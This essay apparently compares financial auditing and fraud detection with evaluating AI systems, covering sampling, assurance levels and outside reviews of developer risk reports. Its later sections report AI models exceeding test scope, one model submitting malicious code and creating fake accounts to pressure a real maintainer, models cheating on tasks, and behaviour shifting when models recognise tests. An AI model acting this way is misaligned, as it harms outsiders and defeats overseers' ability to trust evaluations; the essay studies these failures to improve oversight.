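For an error rate of 5%, *n* is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean invoices. When *q* is small, *n* is close to 3/*q*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is about −*q*. Ruling out a 1% error rate therefore takes about 300 clean items, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million independent trials.

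"95% confidence" means that if the true error rate were 5% or more, at least 95 out of 100 such samples would have contained an error. The chance that the rate is below 5% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. If the auditor had planned to tolerate one error in the sample, they would have needed 93 invoices instead of 59 to rule out a 5% rate.

The audit risk model and the sampling formula fit together. If the sample is the auditor's only test, the auditor can replace the 0.05 in the formula with the highest acceptable detection risk. With a target audit risk of 5% and inherent risk at 100%, better controls then allow smaller samples:

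| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Clean items needed to rule out a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 20% | 25% | 28 |

The required sample size barely changes with the size of the company. A sample of 59 works about as well for ten million invoices as for ten thousand, which is why audits of very large companies are affordable.

Auditors can connect the sample to materiality by treating every dollar as a separate item. If customers owe a company $20 million and an error of $1 million would be material, the auditor needs to rule out an error rate of 5%. The auditor picks 59 dollars at random and checks the invoices that contain them. Each pick is 500 times as likely to land on a $500,000 invoice as on a $1,000 one.

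Many real samples are smaller. The auditor in the payroll example checked 15 of 60 departures. Even if all 15 accounts had closed on time, the auditor could have ruled out ten or more late closures among the 60, but not nine. Auditors accept samples like this when other evidence, such as the quarterly review of accounts, supports the same conclusion.

### Why the calculation transfers poorly to AI

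The formula requires a great deal of testing for machines that seldom fail but can kill people when they do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, whose crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

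A chatbot can get through three million trials much faster, although someone or something has to judge the answers. The harder problem is that the trials would not be a random sample of how people will use the model. A financial auditor draws invoices from a complete list, but an evaluator testing a model before its release has no list of future conversations to draw from and writes questions instead. The evaluator could replay conversations with an older model, but people will ask a more capable model to do different things.

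Test questions also tend to resemble one another. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 questions and has a computer reword each one 100 times. If the model handles all 3,000 safely, the formula appears to rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. But if the model treats every rewording of a question the same way, the evaluator has only 30 independent results, which rule out a failure rate above about 10%.

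Some users search for failures. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then post the successful wording online, where it may work for nearly everyone who copies it. The average failure rate in a test of ordinary questions would not reveal this weakness.

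A single failure by an AI system may also outweigh all its successes. An invoice recorded at $1,000 cannot overstate what a customer owes by more than $1,000, so a financial auditor can calculate the maximum harm from the items left unchecked. The harm from one AI answer that helps somebody make a biological weapon has no such maximum, and there is no common unit for adding it to the harm from a wrongly rejected job application or an incorrect tax calculation.

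The definition of materiality can still help, since it depends on the reader's decision and not on money. An auditor could ask whether a failure would lead a regulator to block a release or a hospital to stop using a tool. The answer would depend on the reader, so the auditor would have to say which reader the threshold was for.

Anthropic's search for past break-ins illustrates several of these difficulties. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The fourth was in another set of transcripts in which models had internet access, which the company had overlooked and noticed only while assembling material for METR.

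Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but all four occurred in tests from one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in one of its own security tests, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The failure rate depends so heavily on the situation that neither figure is the model's "true" rate.

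The large scan could also have missed incidents. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again, but under the sampling formula, four successes show with 95% confidence only that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents (0.47^4 is about 0.05). Even this assumes that undiscovered incidents are no harder to spot than the known ones.

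### Estimating failures that tests have not shown

Researchers can estimate the probability of some rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A model's answers to the same question vary from one attempt to the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer to each question, even when that probability was far too small to show up in ordinary testing. Most questions had tiny probabilities, and a few had much larger ones.

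The highest probability they found rose in a regular pattern as they added questions, so they could measure that pattern on a small set and predict the worst result in a much larger one. The forecasts were useful for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the one they tested, for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals.

One method in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) instead searches for inputs likely to produce the unwanted output, tests many of them, and gives each result less weight to correct for the deliberate selection. Henderson and colleagues used the same kind of correction for tax audits that selected suspicious returns more often. Wu and Hilton estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion much more accurately than plain random sampling could, though only for very small language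 models and simple outputs.

The methods in both studies reduce the number of trials an evaluator needs, but they require the evaluator to specify what kinds of question the model will receive. They therefore do not account for new uses or determined attackers. An auditor could use them to support a narrow statement about a model's behaviour in an existing customer-service product, where past conversations are a fair guide to future ones.

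Auditors can also estimate how many problems they have missed by having two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds ten serious problems, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%, so its eight problems are probably about 40% of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The method underestimates the total if some problems are hard for both teams to find, much as the IRS cannot correct for evasion that all its examiners overlook.

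### What an auditor's opinion promises

A full audit of accounts offers reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence. The auditor states directly that, in their opinion, the accounts give a fair picture "in all material respects". For a company's quarterly accounts, investors usually get only a review, which offers limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for unusual changes in the figures, then reports finding nothing to suggest a material error. A client can also hire an accountant to carry out agreed checks and report the results without an overall conclusion.

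Most published evaluations of AI models use wording close to that of a review, such as "we found no evidence that the model can do this". The value of such a sentence depends on how hard the evaluators looked. A team could write it truthfully after spending two days on a model or three months.

If a full audit turns up no material problem, the auditor gives an unmodified or "clean" opinion. Otherwise the opinion depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor lacks evidence, and on how far the problem spreads:

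| What the auditor found | Confined to part of the accounts | Affecting the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a material error | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: fair "except for" possible errors in that part | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

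An auditor issues a disclaimer when it lacks the evidence to form an opinion, so a disclaimer does not imply wrongdoing. The GAO has issued one on the main accounts of the US government every year since 1997, largely because the Defense Department cannot produce adequate records. The accounts might be nearly right, but the GAO cannot tell.

AI assessments would benefit from the same distinction. A safeguard that failed testing calls for a different response from one the company would not let the auditor test, but a single score or pass mark does not show which of the two happened.

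### Assurance audits of algorithms

Lam, Lange and colleagues adapted the accounting model to algorithms in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) and called the result a criterion audit. An outside body or the auditor first turns a law or standard into specific criteria. The company then submits documents and test results to show that it meets them. The auditor checks whether this evidence is reliable and sufficient before giving an opinion on each criterion.

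New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools but asks for little beyond impact ratios. One set of criteria developed for these audits also covers who in the company is responsible for the tool and whether the company has assessed the tool's risks. An auditor can establish these facts with reasonable assurance because the evidence consists mostly of records like those in a financial audit.

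The auditor therefore gives assurance only that the company governs its algorithm in the required way, and readers have to decide how much they can infer from this about the algorithm's effects. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that accounting firms work within a system of standards, inspections and professional discipline that AI auditors mostly lack. Several members of the team worked for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they had both practical experience and a commercial interest. Their method suits a hiring tool subject to a legal standard better than a frontier model whose dangers nobody has fully listed.

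### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. As with SOC 2, the level describes the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | A possible conclusion | Cost and feasibility |
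|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, through an interface, with some internal information | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice for at least several months, with interviews, decision records and samples of logs | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
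| AAL-3, high | All models and major decisions over several years, with access to weights and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus inspections of hardware, tamper-evident records and several separate audit teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 with heavy investment |

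Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They accept that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. It resembles what accountants call a review. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and has no accounting equivalent.

Each higher level rules out particular errors. An AAL-1 auditor might test a developer's best-known chatbot thoroughly and never learn about an internal version with more permissions and fewer safeguards. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the tested model is the one the company has deployed, which catches a switch of versions but can still miss a system outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor considers every system in scope and uses records of computing power to look for training runs the company has not mentioned.

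An auditor who samples 59 invoices can calculate the chance of missing a 5% error rate, but nobody knows how often an AAL-2 audit would miss a serious danger, or how much less often than an AAL-1 audit. The levels rank audits by effort and access. We can reasonably expect more of both to reveal more, but someone would have to test this, for example by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the auditors find.

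An engagement may also have features of more than one level. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 matched AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, but METR studied only one question, how much AI had sped up the company's research. Labelling the whole engagement "AAL-2" would suggest a broader examination than METR carried out.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of an outside assessment that reached a conclusion without enough evidence to be confident in it. The review concerned misalignment, which here means that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and noted that Anthropic's previous report had rated it "very low".

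Anthropic built its case from eight claims. Several say that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them cause harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Others concern the safeguards, which Anthropic considered "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour.

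Anthropic's argument roughly resembles the audit risk model, with claims about the AI models as inherent risk and claims about safeguards as control risk. But Anthropic described the risk in words instead of the numbers used in the audit risk model. An auditor can test whether an error exceeds $1 million, but two experts could agree on all the evidence about an AI model and still disagree about whether the risk is "low".

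Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They began before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is hard to place on the assurance scale because METR saw a confidential internal document but ran no new tests for the review.

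METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

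In the terms of the audit risk model, METR thought inherent risk was low, doubted the controls, and admitted that its detection risk might be high. A conclusion like that, even if correct in July, can become wrong within a few months because inherent risk rises as models become more capable. The case for safety then has to rest on controls and tests that METR already considered inadequate.

Even the evidence about capabilities had gaps. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR used past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly as large an advance as expected, and that it probably still could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting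 several weeks. This judgment is reasonable evidence about the model's probable abilities, but it is weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails.

An accounting firm in METR's position would probably have to disclaim an opinion, because it would have too little evidence for a clean opinion and would have found nothing that proved the company wrong. METR instead published its best guess and its reasons for doubting it. This is more useful to a regulator who has to decide now, but a company or a newspaper can repeat "METR agrees that the risk is low" and leave out the doubts.

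METR had drawn the same distinction before. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how sensitive its alignment tests for Claude Opus 4.6 were, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research. It agreed with the claim but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the report. It accepted the claim because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

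A single miscounted answer would be trivial in a survey of 10,000 people, but it can be material in a small survey that supports a claim about catastrophe. The SEC similarly says that small errors in accounts can be material.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that verification is the right aim at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring the risk. She proposes that outside groups investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other experts can judge the conclusions. Her argument applies well to claims that risk is "low", but less well to narrower claims that an auditor can already check, such as that staff ran a test before a release.

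METR's disagreement with Anthropic became more specific once it had more access. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after seeing extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is the nearest thing a frontier developer has to a materiality figure, because it marks the point at which a finding should change what the company does. In a financial audit the auditor would set that figure, but Anthropic sets its own thresholds and had revised the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

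## Deception by the company or by the AI system

The sampling formula lets an auditor rule out a 5% error rate with 59 clean invoices, but only if checking a faulty invoice reveals the fault. Checking usually does reveal honest mistakes. A clerk who types $9,100 instead of $1,900 leaves the customer's original order in the file, where the auditor can find it. But someone who invents a sale can also invent the order, the delivery note and the customer's emails.

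Auditing standards define an error as an accidental misstatement and a fraud as a deliberate one. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices are fake. If the auditor recognized every fake, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. If the auditor recognizes only one fake in five, each check has a 1% chance, and 59 checks have a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^59). The auditor would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%. These figures assume that missing one fake doesn't make the auditor more likely to miss the next. If one skilled forger made them all, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

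Fraud by senior managers is harder to catch than fraud by other employees, because senior managers can override internal controls and tell staff how to answer auditors' questions. The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, states that auditors are more likely to miss a fraud than an error. It requires them to stay sceptical but not to be experts in detecting forged documents.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

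Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. It reported large profits from partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, and said trustees held the proceeds for it in bank accounts. By the end of 2019, these accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's assets.

In June 2020 the two Philippine banks named in the paperwork said Wirecard was not a customer and the documents were false. One of them, BDO, said its document carried forged signatures of bank officers. The Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system. Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week later.

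A standard check exposed the fraud. An auditor finds the bank's address independently, writes to the bank, and receives the reply directly rather than through the company. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not obtained such a confirmation from the Singapore bank that had supposedly held much of the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. The trustee's letters looked like outside evidence, but the trustee worked for Wirecard. EY replied that even a robust audit may not uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. That is true in general, but writing to the bank was an ordinary precaution for a balance of this size.

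German prosecutors say Wirecard's accounts were false from 2015, and EY approved each year's accounts up to 2018. The Financial Times had published doubts about the company since 2015, and its 2019 reporting drew on documents from Pav Gill, a former lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

An AI auditor could use the same technique for some claims, for example by asking a developer's cloud provider to confirm how much computing power the developer used. But a developer often stores its models, safety logs and test results on its own computers, and no outside party has a matching record that the auditor could check them against.

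### Who finds fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 15% and external audits only 2–3%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts externally audited.

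These figures make external auditors look worse than they are. Most of the cases were thefts, with a median loss of $104,000, which is too small to be material in a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000. The survey also cannot include frauds that audits deterred or that nobody discovered.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is a better guide to cases like Wirecard, since it examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Auditors exposed 10% of them and employees 17%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed a substantial share. Auditors therefore catch a larger share of large frauds than of petty thefts, but most large frauds are still exposed in other ways.

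### The expectation gap

In 1896 an English judge ruled that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", in a case about a cotton mill whose manager had exaggerated its stock. Auditors today have to plan for the possibility of a material fraud, but their opinion still offers only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of one. Many people nevertheless assume that auditors exist to find fraud. The difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertakes to establish is called the expectation gap.

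Public misunderstanding of auditors' work explains only part of the "expectation gap", though accountants sometimes use the term to suggest that it explains all of it. Some auditors also fall short of their own standards, and investors can reasonably want more than the standards require. A clearer explanation in the audit report would help with the misunderstanding, but it would not have led Wirecard's auditors to write to the company's bank to confirm its balances.

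AI assessments could easily create a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues believe that only the highest of their four assurance levels could rule out material deception by the developer. A reader who learns that outsiders "audited" a developer at a lower level may still assume that the auditors checked whether the developer was lying.

### Arriving without warning

Unannounced inspections give an organisation less time to hide problems. ACFE found that organisations with surprise audits had a median fraud loss roughly half that of organisations without them, and caught frauds in about half the time. Well-run organisations may be more likely to hold surprise audits, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

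The evidence from health care is better, because researchers can compare the same institution on different days. American nursing homes are inspected without notice, but the law limits the time between inspections, so managers can guess roughly when the next one will come. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found in payroll records that staffing rose around the time of the inspection and fell afterwards.

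Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied nearly 2,000 unannounced inspections of American hospitals. Patients admitted during an inspection week had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The gap is small, but it suggests that staff work more carefully during inspections. Inspectors who arrive unannounced prevent a hospital from preparing, but they still don't see an ordinary week.

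Surprise may also matter less than it seems. A randomised trial in Danish hospitals (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that unannounced inspections worked better than announced ones. The inspectors checked compliance with quality standards, and hospitals may find it difficult to improve their compliance at short notice. Unannounced visits probably help most where the evidence is easy to change, such as the number of nurses on duty or the cash in a till.

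### Protecting people who speak up

Employees who report fraud often suffer for it. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases where they could identify an employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. American law prohibits retaliation against people who report securities fraud. It also entitles them to 10% to 30% of what the government collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

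California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to punish certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees also need to be able to reach an outside assessor easily. OpenAI limits which employees Apollo Research may talk to, which restricts the way people most often discover fraud elsewhere.

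Whistleblowers can report only what they know. Somebody at Wirecard knew that the money was missing, but if an AI model behaves differently during tests, perhaps nobody at the company knows.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides only during the official test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars that they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They did the work for a non-profit that had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

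Volkswagen installed software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The company at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. American regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's next year's models until the company explained the excess pollution, and it confessed in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

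The laboratory test alone might never have exposed the deception. That took a comparison between the test and ordinary use, and a regulator that could block sales until the company explained the difference. An AI evaluator with a contract can sometimes make such a comparison, but it cannot block sales.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model can learn this without anyone designing it to, because its training text includes discussions of how people test AI, and artificial scenarios often differ from real work in ways a capable model can notice. By contrast, a ledger does not react to being audited, and Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that recognised emissions tests.

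Researchers measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by asking it, by searching its chain of thought for signs of suspicion, or by examining its internal activity. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests.

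*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes more recent figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted only suspicions that the model put into words. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Similarly, an auditor who learned that a company often changed its routine on inspection days would want to know what it changed.

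A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that they could complete by cheating. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the design is the right one because it changes only what the model is told about being tested.

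### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one computer-security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

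Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and stated that they were simulated. It treated real people as part of a test, which is the reverse of the Volkswagen case, where the car's software detected a test and made the car behave better.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples.

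Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the model's reasoning supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to continue. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". It does not fit neatly into the accountant's categories of error and fraud, because nobody can yet establish what a model intends, and its written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

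They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which its reasoning stated that the results from its tools were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
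| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 appear far safer, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

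A model's awareness that it may be in a test can bias the result in either direction. It may behave unusually well, which makes the test understate the danger, or it may conclude that its surroundings are fake and attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, which makes the test overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model might have left its targets alone if it had believed they were real, although the attacks broke its instructions even inside a simulation. Mythos 5's figure is more informative because the same model had already attacked a real person.

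### More realistic tests

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating the model's use in the company's own coding work. Unannounced inspections and mystery shoppers are close counterparts in ordinary auditing, as are audit studies in social science.

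Realistic tests of dangerous behaviour can harm real people. UK AISI's original challenge was realistic partly because it gave models access to the open internet, which allowed Mythos 5 to reach a real maintainer. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer gives models this access as standard. Its follow-up tests were fully simulated and could not harm anyone, but Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident because it recognised simulations too often. Better simulations may go unrecognised for a while, until more capable models learn to detect those too.

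### Studying the model's internals

A researcher can look inside a model for signals that it is treating a situation as a test, weaken them, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common. This kind of experiment could provide the figure that cheema wants from the newer system cards.

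AI auditors can measure a model's internal signals, but financial auditors cannot examine a finance director's brain. They can read emails that reveal a plan, and engineers later found the relevant instructions in Volkswagen's software, but in both cases a person had written the evidence down. A model's internal signals need interpretation. In the Mythos 5.2 audits, another model judged whether the measurements connected awareness to a choice, so the 43% figure depends partly on how accurate its judgments were.

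### Evidence from real use

The third reply is to examine what models do in actual work. This has the strongest precedent in auditing, because accountants check real transactions and the Volkswagen researchers measured cars on real roads. AI can also search far more records than a person could read. Anthropic's scan for past break-ins, mostly of transcripts from tests and training, resembled an auditor checking every record instead of a sample. A scan of customers' conversations or of the developer's own internal use would be closer to the Volkswagen road tests, though it would raise privacy questions.

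Checking every record helps only if the checker can recognise a problem. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Wirecard's trustee letters posed a similar problem, because that evidence also came from the party being audited. A monitor could reduce the problem by comparing a model's explanation with independent records of what it did, such as the accounts it opened and the code it sent.

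Real use also reveals a danger only after people have been exposed to it. A regulator could accept that for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad refunds, and correct the fault later. Evidence from use would come too late for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so evaluators have to rely on tests even when the model may recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test, unless the evaluators have measured how much recognising a test changes its behaviour.

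## Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

Wirecard chose and paid its own auditor, as most companies that need an audit do. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Lawsuits, professional discipline and the fear of disgrace give auditors reasons to be strict. Whether those reasons outweigh the commercial pressure depends largely on who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

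### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had used partnerships that its finance chief ran to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It had also just admitted overstating several years of profits by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had approved the accounts every year.

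In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff were partly checking their own firm's work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they thought the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, from advising on the account. Bass had objected to some of Enron's transactions.

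Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them. But the Houston partners who served Enron depended on that one client for their standing in the firm. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

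The audit fee alone gave Enron's auditor a strong reason to keep the company happy, though many accounts of the scandal blame the consulting fees. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and what a company had paid its auditor for internal auditing or for designing financial computer systems. Corrections were more common among companies that had paid their auditor more for miscellaneous other services.

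Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from selling its audit clients most kinds of consulting, including the two services above. The firm may still sell them tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. That committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee in place of the managers. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave that client's audit after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year.

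Some of these rules would have changed little at Enron. Its chief accounting officer had moved there from Andersen in 1991, so a one-year wait would not have mattered. Companies still pay their own auditors under these rules, and a new lead partner would have worked for the same firm and faced the same pressure to keep Enron as a client.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test of a different system is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

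Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

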